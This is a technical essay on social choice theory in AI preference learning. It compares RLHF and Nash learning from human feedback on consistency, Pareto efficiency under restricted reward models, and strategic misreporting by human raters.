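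NLHF loses this property if developers replace votes with majority labels before running it. In one group of 100 raters, 40 rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 20 rank B ≻ C ≻ A and 40 rank C ≻ A ≻ B. In another, 40 rank B ≻ A ≻ C, 40 rank A ≻ C ≻ B and 20 rank C ≻ B ≻ A. Each group has a majority cycle, so NLHF on majority labels would give each response a probability of one third. But in the combined population, A beats both B and C by 120 to 80, so NLHF always gives A. Ordinary NLHF doesn't violate the property here, because it uses the margins and would choose a different lottery in each group.

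Population-consistency does not cover groups that choose differently, and such disagreement may be common. In votes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, Khalaf and colleagues found pairs of models for which two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about the winner more than 40% of the time.

They also give an example of how much the relative sizes of the groups can matter. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, by 80 to 20 each time. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20, so their preferences form a cycle. If slightly more than half of the votes come from English speakers, the maximal lottery always gives model 1. If slightly fewer than half do, it gives models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

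### Why a rule without randomness can't meet both conditions

Borda's rule is population-consistent but not cloning-consistent. Ranked pairs is cloning-consistent but not population-consistent. Brandl and colleagues proved that no non-random rule can have both properties, even if it may declare several winners when there is a tie. (The theorem assumes that ties are rare, since otherwise a rule could simply declare too many winners.)

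Condorcet's example with 81 voters shows why ranked pairs fails population-consistency. Saari divided the voters into balanced groups of 30 and three, and a third group of the remaining 48. In each balanced group, A, B and C must tie for first under any rule that treats all options alike. In the third group, B is the only winner. B therefore wins in all three groups, so population-consistency requires B to win overall. But A is the Condorcet winner among all 81 voters, so ranked pairs chooses A alone. The same problem arises for any non-random rule that treats all voters and options alike and always chooses the Condorcet winner alone.

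*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the result for cloning-consistent rules by constructing six groups of voters, in each of which both A and B must win. In one group, half of the voters rank A ≻ C ≻ B and half rank B ≻ C ≻ A. B and C are clones, and removing C leaves a tie between A and B, so A must win. A and C are also clones, so B must win for the same reason. By population-consistency, A and B must both win in every combination of the six groups. The groups differ enough that these combinations cover a whole region of possible electorates, where small changes in the votes don't break the tie, so ties are not rare.

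A lottery avoids the problem because it can represent a tie more precisely. In a balanced cycle, A, B and C must each be acceptable winners under a non-random rule. The only maximal lottery is an equal mixture of the three, which doesn't imply that always choosing B would be acceptable.

### What makes maximal lotteries unique

Population-consistency and composition-consistency are the two conditions, mentioned earlier, that only maximal lotteries meet together among probabilistic rules. The theorem of Brandl and colleagues also needs some further conditions, and its original version described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt restate it for finite numbers of voters and weaken one of the conditions. For nearly every condition, they give a rule that meets all the others but differs from maximal lotteries:

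| Condition | What it requires | Another rule that would qualify without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population-consistency | Groups that choose the same lottery also choose it together | Maximal lotteries with each margin cubed |
| Composition-consistency | Clones share their probability as they would on their own | Random dictatorship |
| Faithfulness | If one voter prefers y to z, the rule doesn't insist on z | Maximal lotteries with every ranking reversed |
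| Resolvability | Adding one suitable voter can break any tie | A rule that accepts every lottery |
| Continuity | A small enough group can only break ties | Maximal lotteries without the boundary cases in a tie |
| Convexity | Any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is acceptable | Maximal lotteries with only rational probabilities |

The theorem also assumes that copying the whole electorate doesn't change the result, and it is still unknown whether this is necessary.

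The rule with cubed margins meets Shi and colleagues' conditions for Condorcet and Smith consistency, so those conditions allow many payoffs in the NLHF game. Population-consistency is a reason to choose the plain margin.

Each vote involves only a finite list of alternatives, but the theorem requires an infinite supply of them because its proof splits options into as many clones as necessary. With a finite supply of five or more alternatives, other rules can also accept some lotteries that aren't maximal, and with four or more, they can reject some that are. Brandl and Brandt report that any lottery such a rule accepts is still approximately maximal. Assuming an infinite supply suits language models fairly well, since there is almost always another way to word a response.

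Composition-consistency forces majority rule whenever there are only two responses. Suppose 60 raters rank A ≻ C ≻ B and 40 rank B ≻ C ≻ A, and let x be the probability that a rule gives to the winner of a 60–40 vote. A and C are clones and both beat B by 60 to 40, so B should get 1 − x. But B and C are also clones, and both lose to A by 60 to 40, so together they should get 1 − x. Since C beats B by 60 to 40, B should get a fraction 1 − x of that, or (1 − x)². The two answers agree only if x is 0 or 1, and the other conditions rule out 0. So the rule must always choose the majority's response, and in a direct vote between A and B, B gets zero probability even though 40 raters prefer it.

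Someone who thinks the 40 raters should have some influence therefore has a reason to reject composition-consistency. Random dictatorship would choose B 40% of the time, and it is both population-consistent and cloning-consistent. But, like plurality, it generally needs more information than pooled pairwise votes contain.

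## When every rater agrees: Pareto efficiency and restricted reward models

Composition-consistency is open to dispute, but hardly anyone objects to Pareto efficiency, also called unanimity. Under this condition, if every rater prefers y to z, a method must not favour z over y. Large groups of raters seldom agree completely, but Halpern and colleagues think the condition is still worth studying. A method that violates it ignores the strongest agreement raters can show, and every standard voting rule satisfies it.

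### Both methods pass in the ideal case

Assume that each rater has a transitive ranking and always votes according to it. Suppose every rater prefers y to z. Any rater who prefers z to a third response w must then also prefer y to w, so

P(y ≻ w) ≥ P(z ≻ w) for every third response w.

With a free score for each response, BT fitting ranks responses by Borda score. Against third responses, y does at least as well as z. Against z, y wins, while z only ties with itself. Against y, y ties with itself, while z loses. Therefore

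Borda(y) − Borda(z) ≥ ½ · (q(y) + q(z)) > 0,

and y gets the higher score.

For NLHF, let p be a maximal lottery. No response beats p on average, and p ties with itself, so every response with positive probability in p must also tie with p. If z were one of these responses, V(z, p) would be zero. But y does at least as well as z against every third response and beats z by the largest possible margin, so V(y, p) would be at least p(z), which is positive. Then y would beat p, which is impossible, so z must have probability zero.

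This is more than some definitions require. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires only that y get at least as much probability as z. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) uses ex post efficiency, a stricter standard under which z must get none. RLHF without a penalty also meets the stricter standard, because it gives only the highest-scoring response.

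Maximal lotteries also pass a version of the test that compares whole lotteries. Suppose every rater is more likely to prefer a draw from q to a draw from p than the reverse. V(q, p) averages the difference between these two probabilities over the raters, so it is positive, and p is not maximal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem that uses unanimity over lotteries, equal treatment of raters, and independence of irrelevant alternatives to single out maximal lotteries.

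The results depend on how the raters vote. Suppose z contains an error that all raters notice when comparing z with y but overlook when comparing it with w. All raters choose y over z, but z beats w 90% of the time and y beats w only 30% of the time. The pooled votes now form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives z a probability of 18%. With two responses like w instead of one, BT fitting would also rank z above y. But both proofs still work if the raters make only ordinary random errors. If each rater votes according to a BT model with their own utilities, y still beats every third response more often than z does.

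### What a linear reward can express

A real reward model can't give every response a free score, because it has to score responses that no rater has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest restricted case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of d numbers, its features φ(y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

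r(y) = θ · φ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y).

Training adjusts only the weights θ and leaves the features fixed. A developer can build such a model by removing the final layer of a language model, using the remaining layers to turn text into features, and training one new layer on top. Many developers also train the features, so the linear case is a simplification.

Linear rewards can't produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses with a single feature, equal to 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest to lowest feature value, and a negative weight reverses the order, so the middle response never comes first.

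Restricting rewards to linear functions of the features rules out the natural winner in an example from Ge and colleagues. Six responses each have +1 or −1 on one of three features and 0 on the other two. A seventh, D, has ¼ on all three. Three raters each put a different response first, and all of them put D second. D beats every other response by at least two votes to one and has the highest Borda score, with 15 points to the runner-up's 14. But D's reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the other six responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so no linear reward can put D first. More generally, a response whose features are an average of other responses' features can never have the highest linear reward on its own. If balanced answers lie between one-sided ones in the feature space,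 a linear reward model can't pick a balanced answer even when Borda's rule would.

### How a fitted reward can overrule everyone

BT fitting may choose a linear reward that contradicts a preference all raters share. This can happen even when each rater's own ranking is linear in the features, in which case copying any one rater's weights would respect every shared preference.

Suppose the features are length and accuracy. Of 100 raters, 80 give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2. The other 20 dislike long answers and give length a weight of −2 and accuracy a weight of 1. Each prompt has two responses, which differ by one unit of length and sometimes also by one unit of accuracy:

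| First response compared with second | Share of comparisons | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, equally accurate | 49% | 80% | 75% |
| Longer, more accurate | 49% | 80% | 83% |
| Shorter, more accurate | 2% | 100% | 35% |

All 100 raters value accuracy, but their choices in the first two rows don't show it. In those rows, the 80 raters choose the longer response whether or not it is more accurate, and the other 20 reject it either way. Fitting only those rows would give length a weight of log 4 (about 1.39) and accuracy a weight of zero, which matches both results exactly. The third row raises the weight of accuracy, but its comparisons are too rare to raise it enough. The fitted weights are about 1.08 for length and 0.48 for accuracy, so the reward model scores the shorter, more accurate response 0.6 lower than the longer one. With a small enough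 τ, RLHF would then almost always give the response that all 100 raters rejected.

More votes in the same proportions wouldn't help. The order becomes correct only when the third kind of comparison makes up more than about 4.6% of the data. If the scores were unrestricted, there would be no conflict, because the model could fit each prompt separately.

### The theorem of Ge and colleagues

Uneven data aren't necessary for this failure. Ge and colleagues prove that it can occur even when every rater ranks every response, so that each pair gets the same number of votes. Their theorem covers any method that minimises

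Σ n(y ≻ z) · ℓ(r(z) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and n(y ≻ z) is the number of raters who prefer y to z. The function ℓ must be convex and must somewhere fall below its value at zero. It must also either never decrease or be strictly convex. The logistic loss of BT fitting meets these conditions, and so do the exponential and hinge losses. For every such loss, there are responses and raters for which the best linear reward scores z above y although every rater prefers y.

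Their construction makes the unanimous comparison slight instead of rare. It begins with three responses, A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). Suppose the loss is logistic, 60 raters rank the responses A ≻ B ≻ C, and 40 rank them C ≻ B ≻ A. Each pair then splits 60 to 40, so by symmetry the best scores without the feature restriction are evenly spaced. The first feature also spaces the responses evenly, at 2, 1 and 0, so the best fit uses that feature alone, with weights of about (0.27, 0).

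Each response then gets a near-copy. A′ and B′ have slightly less of the first feature than A and B. C′ has slightly less of the first feature than C and slightly more of the second. The 60 raters rank the six responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the 40 rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A, so everyone prefers C′ to C. Twelve of the 15 pairs repeat the original three comparisons four times each with slightly different features, which keeps the weights close to (0.27, 0). Since the second feature has almost no weight and C′ has less of the first, C′ scores lower than C. If the copies differ from the originals by 0.05 on each feature that changes, the fitted weights are about (0.23, 0.07), and C still scores higher than C′.

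(The published proof gives the larger group weights of (1, 1), which would actually rank C above C′. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that the proof contains an incorrect value that can be corrected. Weights of (1, 2) work in the version above.)

C and C′ are at the bottom of the fitted ranking, so if all six responses were available, RLHF with a small τ would choose A and nobody would notice the mistake. The length-and-accuracy example is worse because the rejected response ranks first for its prompt.

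Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why the fit favors some comparisons over others. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, because the model then assigns very low probability to the votes on the other side. Disagreement therefore limits the size of the weights. Common comparisons, and those between responses with very different features, have the most influence on how the fit distributes weight within that limit.

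A fitted reward can contradict even a single rater if the length of θ, the vector of fitted weights, is explicitly limited. Suppose a rater has weights (0.5, 1) and compares three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater ranks the first response highest and the third above the second. If the developer requires θ to have length 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because the first response wins its two comparisons mainly on that feature. The second response then scores above the third, contrary to the rater's vote. Without the length limit, the fit could use larger weights that satisfy all three comparisons.

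The theorem also shows that BT fitting can fail pairwise majority consistency. In the six-response construction, the 60 raters' ranking is the majority ranking, and a linear reward can produce it, but BT fitting doesn't. This is less surprising than the failure on unanimity, since BT fitting can contradict majorities even when rewards are unrestricted. The failure on unanimity comes entirely from restricting the reward. According to Ge and colleagues, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia had already shown that BT fitting respects unanimity when rewards are unrestricted.

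### A repair based on Copeland's rule

Training on majority labels partly solves the problem. With free scores, it turns BT fitting into Copeland's rule. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to these labels returns the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. But they also prove that no linear method can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each pairwise vote.

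The proof uses a larger version of the example with D. One response beats all the others by majority but can't have the highest linear reward, so the method has to rank another response above it. Whichever response that is, Ge and colleagues construct five raters who produce the same majorities but all prefer the majority winner to that response. The method gives the same ranking whenever the majorities are the same, so it overrules these raters' unanimous preference.

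A method therefore needs information about which preferences are unanimous as well as which response won each vote. Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). It considers the responses that some linear reward could rank first while respecting every unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the most pairwise victories. It then keeps first place fixed, fills second place in the same way, and continues down the ranking. LCPO satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and it ranks a response first if more than half of the raters do. If a rater moves the winner up in their ranking, it remains the winner.

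LCPO provides these guarantees but can require a lot of computation. To fill each place in the ranking, it may have to solve a linear program for every remaining response, for a total of up to m(m + 1)/2 programs for m responses. That is 210 programs for 20 responses and about two million for 2,000. Unlike Borda's rule, LCPO also isn't population-consistent. And if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, LCPO can't return a ranking. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every rater's ranking is linear in the features, an assumption a developer can't check without complete rankings.

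Small samples can also make a divided population look unanimous. LCPO doesn't need complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities and unanimous preferences from samples. But if a population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time. Treating each such agreement as binding would add many constraints based on sampling error.

Other voting rules also lose properties when the ranking has to be linear. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences, normally respects unanimity, but Ge and colleagues show that it no longer does when it has to choose among linear rankings.

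### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible doesn't by itself guarantee unanimity. They have in mind training guided by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a rater. Unanimity then means that if one response is better than another on every principle, it should get a higher reward. The condition is more relevant in this setting because a few principles will agree far more often than thousands of people will.

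Hollender and Kraiczy's first theorem covers rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in two features, x and y. One principle, with two thirds of the votes, favours x, and the other favours y. In the data, almost every gain in x comes with a larger loss in y. The responses the majority principle prefers therefore have more x but a lower total x + y, so the reward −x − y ranks them as the majority does. Hollender and Kraiczy place the responses so that this reward gives exactly the score gaps that best fit the votes, and no other polynomial of the same degree does. They then add a response with slightly more x and slightly more y than an existing one. Both principles prefer the new response, but the fitted reward scores it lower because the reward falls as x and y increase.

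For polynomials of degree k, the construction needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A second theorem extends the failure to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of the weights. The number of responses needed for these networks grows roughly with the cube of the width. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure also extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

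The theorems show that for each reward model of a fixed size, some dataset makes it violate Pareto efficiency. They don't show that a large model fails on an ordinary dataset. A model with enough capacity to score every training response freely would satisfy Pareto efficiency on those responses, but not necessarily on new ones.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* raises a different doubt about richer features. It divides a reward model's excess loss, the loss above that of perfect predictions, into two parts. One part comes from features that don't distinguish between some responses, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from cycles in the pooled votes, and it tends to grow, because detailed features reveal cycles that coarse ones hide. In experiments with three preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate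 level of detail. In principle, though, if the score can be any function of the features, more detailed features can't raise the lowest possible loss, because the model can ignore the extra detail.

Hollender and Kraiczy have more success when they choose which responses to compare. In the linear model, the raters' votes on a pair depend only on the direction of the difference between the two feature lists. The length of that difference affects only how much the pair counts in the loss. They prove that BT fitting and many similar methods respect unanimity if the differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two raters have different directions. This holds for every pair of responses in the feature space, including pairs that no rater has compared.

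With such even data, and for weights of a given size, each rater's loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that rater's own. Fitted weights that contradict a unanimous preference can't be the best fit, because turning them towards the direction everyone prefers reduces their angle to every rater's weights and so lowers the total loss.

Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths of the differences vary with direction, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even under the ideal conditions. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences before they calculate the loss. Covering all directions is much harder when a response has hundreds of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take. A partial correction may still help. In the length-and-accuracy example, tripling the weight of the third kind of comparison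 would be enough to put the better response first.

### The cost of imposing the conditions

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes the features and votes as given and calculates how far a reward must depart from linearity to meet the conditions. Each response y gets its own correction s(y), making its reward θ · φ(y) + s(y). A linear program finds the smallest total correction that puts the preferred response ahead by at least η on every unanimous pair and on the majority pairs. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops some majority constraints to break them, but never a unanimous one. Unlike LCPO, it always returns an answer, and it needs only one linear program.

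The total correction is at most η · ⌊m²/4⌋ for m responses, so a small η can keep it small. We can infer little from this bound about how well a linear reward works, because it comes from setting all the feature weights to zero and letting the corrections produce the whole ranking. A new response has no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training. For this reason, a second version of the program also penalises the linear part for each constraint it misses.

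The researchers tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 of these votes and 768 features per statement. The table shows how often the linear part alone contradicted the raters:

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
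|---|---|---|
| Linear BT fitting | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

So linear BT fitting sometimes contradicts a unanimous preference on real votes, but not often, and "unanimous" here means only that five people agreed. The comparison with the new methods is of limited use because it tests them on the same pairs they were trained on. With 500 questions and four statements each, there are 1,500 independent score gaps to fit, which is only about twice the number of features. A method built to satisfy the constraints should do well on these pairs, and the figures don't show how well it would rank new statements.

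### Nash methods don't escape

The proof for NLHF assumed exact preference probabilities. In practice, these probabilities come from a preference model fitted by maximum likelihood, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes. This model also has a limited number of parameters.

No guarantee can cover every kind of preference model, because reward models are a special case of preference models. A preference model that predicts votes from a weighted sum of the differences in length and accuracy is the same as the linear BT model above. With that model, NLHF would use the same wrong prediction of 35% and always give the response that everyone rejected.

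A preference model that reads both responses together can be much more flexible than a reward model, but unlike a reward model, it can predict the unanimous vote correctly and still be inconsistent about third responses. Suppose every rater prefers y to z, y beats w by 52 to 48, and z beats w by 51 to 49. NLHF should always give y. If the model predicts 98% for y over z, 49% for y over w and 53% for z over w, its predictions form a cycle, and the policy gives w 92% of the time, y 6% and z 2%. No prediction is off by more than three percentage points, but the policy sometimes gives z, even though every rater prefers y to it. BT fitting with free scores would still rank y well above z given the same three predictions.

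Small errors can let in only a small amount of z, at least. Suppose the model predicts that y beats z by a margin of m, but that z does better than y against third responses by a margin of at most e. If z is in the lottery, y must not beat the lottery, so what y gains against y and z can't exceed what it loses against the rest. This gives (p(y) + p(z)) · m ≤ e, and z's probability is at most e/m. In the example, e is 0.08 and m is 0.96, so the limit is about 8%. (The argument requires the predictions for the two orders of each pair to add up to 1.)

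The policy can cause the same failure even if the preference model is exact. In the length-and-accuracy example, suppose the policy must give either the longer response on every prompt or the shorter response on every prompt. Always giving the longer response wins 80% of the votes on 98% of prompts and none on the rest, which is 78% overall. NLHF will therefore choose it, and on the remaining 2% of prompts every user gets the response that all the raters rejected. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a form of self-play converges for policies with limited parameters. Convergence means that training reaches the solution of its game, but it doesn't correct errors in the preference model or let the policy make distinctions it can't represent.

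The theorems of Ge and colleagues and of Hollender and Kraiczy concern rewards and do not settle what happens with neural preference models that judge two responses together. Halpern and colleagues' June 2026 survey describes the unanimity failures of restricted rewards but gives no corresponding result for these models. It would be useful to measure how often these models reverse unanimous votes on real data, as the Habermas Machine test did for linear rewards.

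## Raters who misreport: how each method can be manipulated

So far every rater has voted for the response they prefer, apart from random error. But a rater who knows how a method combines votes may get a better result by voting against their own preference. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a result they like better by misreporting than by voting honestly, whatever the others report.

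Few methods are strategyproof, meaning that a rater can never gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a rule that always picks a single response without using chance, and that allows at least three responses to win, is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, where one fixed rater's favourite always wins. The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two responses, which is strategyproof because voting for the response you like less can only help it win.

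### Honesty when the result is a lottery

NLHF can return a lottery, so we need to know when a rater prefers one lottery to another. The usual standard is stochastic dominance. Lottery p dominates lottery q for a rater if, for every response x, p is at least as likely as q to give something the rater likes at least as much as x. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) notes that this holds exactly when p gives at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking.

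Many lotteries can't be compared this way. For a rater who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, a coin toss between A and C neither dominates B nor is dominated by it. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) distinguishes two standards. Strong strategyproofness requires the lottery a rater gets by reporting honestly to dominate every lottery they could get by lying. Weak strategyproofness only requires that no lie leads to a lottery that strictly dominates the one from honest reporting.

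Gibbard showed in 1977 that every lottery rule meeting the strong standard is a random mixture of strategyproof rules called unilaterals and duples, as the theorem is stated in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022). A unilateral depends on only one rater's ranking, and a duple chooses only between two responses fixed in advance.

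Random dictatorship is the main exception, because raters can't gain by misreporting. It draws a rater at random and gives their favourite response. A rater's report matters only if they are drawn, and the rule then gives whatever response they named. Brandl and colleagues cite a corollary of Gibbard's theorem that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never give a response when there is another that every rater prefers.

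Other mixtures do give probability to such responses. *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) mentions a rule that gives each response a probability proportional to its Borda score. One can run it by drawing a random pair of responses and a random rater, then giving the response that rater chooses. The rule is strategyproof, but in the 51/49 example it gives C 16% of the time, although all 100 raters prefer B to C.

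### A lie that works against Bradley-Terry fitting

BT fitting with a small τ gives the response with the highest Borda score every time, and this makes it easy to manipulate. In the 51/49 example, B wins. Suppose the 51 raters who hold A ≻ B ≻ C falsely report A ≻ C ≻ B:

| Response | Borda score, honest votes | Borda score after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.745 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.245 | 0.50 |

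A now wins, as the 51 wanted. They already ranked A first and couldn't raise its score, so they lowered B's by voting for C over B. Voting theorists call this burying. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), Siththaranjan and colleagues had already pointed out that RLHF's link to Borda gives raters a reason to misreport.

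The lie is hard to carry out, though, because each liar lowers B's score by only 0.005, so at least 48 of the 51 must take part. It is also risky, because it raises C's score to within 0.01 of A's. If three of the other 49 raters then reported C ≻ B ≻ A, C would win with 0.515. Those three would be better off, since they prefer C to A, while the 51 would get their last choice instead of their second.

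Smaller lies can work when the scores are close. Among the 23 raters from the first section, C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Nine raters hold B ≻ C ≻ A. If two of them report B ≻ A ≻ C instead, C drops to 23 points and A rises to 22, so B wins.

If the responses had probabilities proportional to their Borda scores, the lie by the 51 would only hurt them. A's probability would stay at 34%, while B's would fall from 50% to 33% and C's would rise from 16% to 33%. The lie helps them under RLHF with a small τ because the model then almost always produces the response with the top score, so the 51 don't care what happens to the responses below A.

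### A lie that works against NLHF

In the 51/49 example, no rater gains by misreporting under NLHF. The 51 already get their favourite, A, which beats both alternatives by at least 51 to 49 whatever the other 49 report.

NLHF is vulnerable when a group can create a cycle by misreporting. Suppose 45 raters hold B ≻ A ≻ C, 30 hold A ≻ B ≻ C and 25 hold C ≻ A ≻ B. A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 75 to 25, so NLHF always gives A. Now suppose the 45 bury A by reporting B ≻ C ≻ A. In the reported votes, C beats A by 70 to 30, A still beats B by 55 to 45, and B still beats C by 75 to 25. These results form a cycle with margins of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, and the maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 40% and C 10%.

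Whether the 45 gain from the lie depends on how much they value A, their second choice. Let their favourite, B, be worth 1 to them, their last choice, C, be worth 0, and A be worth u. Honest votes give them A for certain, which is worth u. The lie gives them A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1, which is worth 0.5u + 0.4 on average. They therefore gain from lying if u is below 0.8.

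The same lie works even better against BT fitting. With honest votes, A's Borda score is 0.65 and B's is 0.60, so both methods start by choosing A:

| Raters who lie | BT fitting ranks first | NLHF gives | The lie pays under NLHF if u is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A 100% | – |
| 11 | B | A 100% | – |
| 26 | B | A 81%, B 3%, C 16% | 0.17 |
| 45 | B | A 50%, B 40%, C 10% | 0.80 |

Under BT fitting, 11 lying raters are enough to get B every time, with no risk of getting C. Under NLHF, lying changes nothing unless more than 25 raters do it, and a group barely larger than that mostly helps C. A group that overestimates how many of its members will lie as planned can easily end up worse off.

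But a single rater can manipulate NLHF too. The 23 raters' votes form a cycle, and the lottery gives A 27%, B 64% and C 9%. Suppose one of the nine raters who hold B ≻ C ≻ A reports C ≻ B ≻ A instead. B's win over C shrinks from 13–10 to 12–11, and the lottery becomes A 11%, B 78% and C 11%. This rater's first choice is now more likely and their last choice less likely, so misreporting raises their expected utility for any utilities that fit their true ranking.

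The rater has made B more likely to be chosen by ranking it lower. This could never happen under Borda's rule, but it works here because A's share of the lottery depends on B's margin over C. If a second rater did the same, C would beat B by 12 to 11 and win outright, so each of these raters would prefer that exactly one of them misreport.

Aziz and colleagues give an even smaller example. Five voters produce a cycle in which every pairwise vote splits 3 to 2, so each option has a probability of one third. One voter, whose true ranking is A ≻ C ≻ B, reports A ≻ B ≻ C instead and raises A's probability to three fifths.

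### What maximal lotteries still guarantee

These examples show that maximal lotteries fail even weak strategyproofness under stochastic dominance. Aziz and colleagues prove that they do meet a still weaker standard, based on what they call the sure-thing principle. It counts a lie as successful only if the rater prefers every response that the lie adds to every response it removes. Any response that stays in the lottery must keep its probability, and must rank below those added and above those removed. (If several lotteries are maximal, the result requires choosing one that uses as many responses as possible.)

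This guarantee also stops a group from lying to replace one fixed answer with another that they all prefer. If A beats B and everyone in the group prefers B to A, they are already voting for B over A, so lying can't stop A from winning that vote. Under BT fitting, the 51 did replace B with A by lying. Aziz and colleagues note that Borda's and Copeland's rules are both open to such lies, so training on majority labels wouldn't prevent them. The guarantee doesn't cover the lie by the 45, because A stays in the lottery with a different probability and the lie adds C, which they like less than A.

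A second guarantee depends on a different way of comparing lotteries. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* assumes that a rater prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when one answer is drawn from each, the answer from p is more likely to be the one the rater likes better. Under this assumption, no single rater can gain by lying if the honest report, the lie, or both would produce one answer with certainty.

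To see why, suppose honest votes make w the Condorcet winner and one rater's lie changes the outcome to a lottery q. With honest votes, w beats every other response by at least one vote, so its expected lead over q is at least 1 − q(w). After the lie, w no longer beats q, so the lie must have reduced that lead by at least 1 − q(w). Even when lying, one rater contributes no less than −(1 − q(w)) to the lead, so their honest contribution must have been at least zero. This means q is no more likely to give the rater a response they prefer to w than one they like less.

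Brandl and colleagues state more broadly that maximal lotteries can't be manipulated when there is a Condorcet winner. This is true of a single rater who compares lotteries by whether a better or a worse response is more likely. It isn't true of groups, as the example of the 45 shows, or of a rater who maximises expected utility. Suppose three raters hold B ≻ A ≻ C, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. A wins, but if the first rater reports B ≻ C ≻ A, each response gets a probability of one third. The first rater is then as likely to get something better than A as something worse, so the lie brings no gain by that comparison. But if this rater values A less than half as much as B, and C at zero, the lie raises their expected utility.

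The guarantee also fails when neither result is a fixed answer. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* reports a finding by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker that maximal lotteries can be manipulated in most cases where every option loses to another. A different rule wouldn't help much, because with four or more options and an odd number of voters (at least five), every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists can be manipulated by this standard.

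The paper also concludes that no method that uses only the margins, including BT fitting and NLHF, can be strategyproof by this standard if it always picks a response when every rater ranks it first and gives the same result when the whole electorate is copied. A rule that Richard Potthoff proposed in 1970 avoids this problem when there are three options. It picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each option a one-third chance, so the sizes of the majorities in a cycle don't affect the result.

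Maximal lotteries do better against the kind of manipulation in Moulin's theorem, where people gain by abstaining. A rater who votes is at least as likely to do better as to do worse than if they had abstained. However, voting may still lower their expected utility.

### One strategic rater, and the price of stopping them

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters who try to steer the final policy towards their own utility. They assume that rewards are linear and that each rater's votes follow a BT model. A rater lies by voting as if their reward had different weights. They first examine two methods that estimate each rater's reward separately, and neither is strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' total utility, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of the worst-off rater.

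A single rater who lies can make Pessimistic Social Welfare choose a far worse answer. In a simplified version of the paper's example, ten raters care only a little about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh cares only about seeing a product mentioned, with a weight of 1, the maximum allowed. One answer scores 9.99 for accuracy and zero for everything else. The other scores 0.01 for mentioning the product and 10 for emojis, which nobody cares about. The first answer is worth 9.99 in total and the second 0.01. But if the eleventh rater claims to care only about emojis, with a weight of 1, the second answer seems to be worth 10, and the method chooses it.

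This doesn't carry over directly to standard RLHF, which pools the votes. The ten honest raters would each choose the accurate answer about 73% of the time. Even if the liar always voted for the other answer, the accurate one would still win about 66% of the pooled vote. Estimating each rater's reward separately accounts for how much people care, but also lets one person exaggerate without the limit that a single vote imposes.

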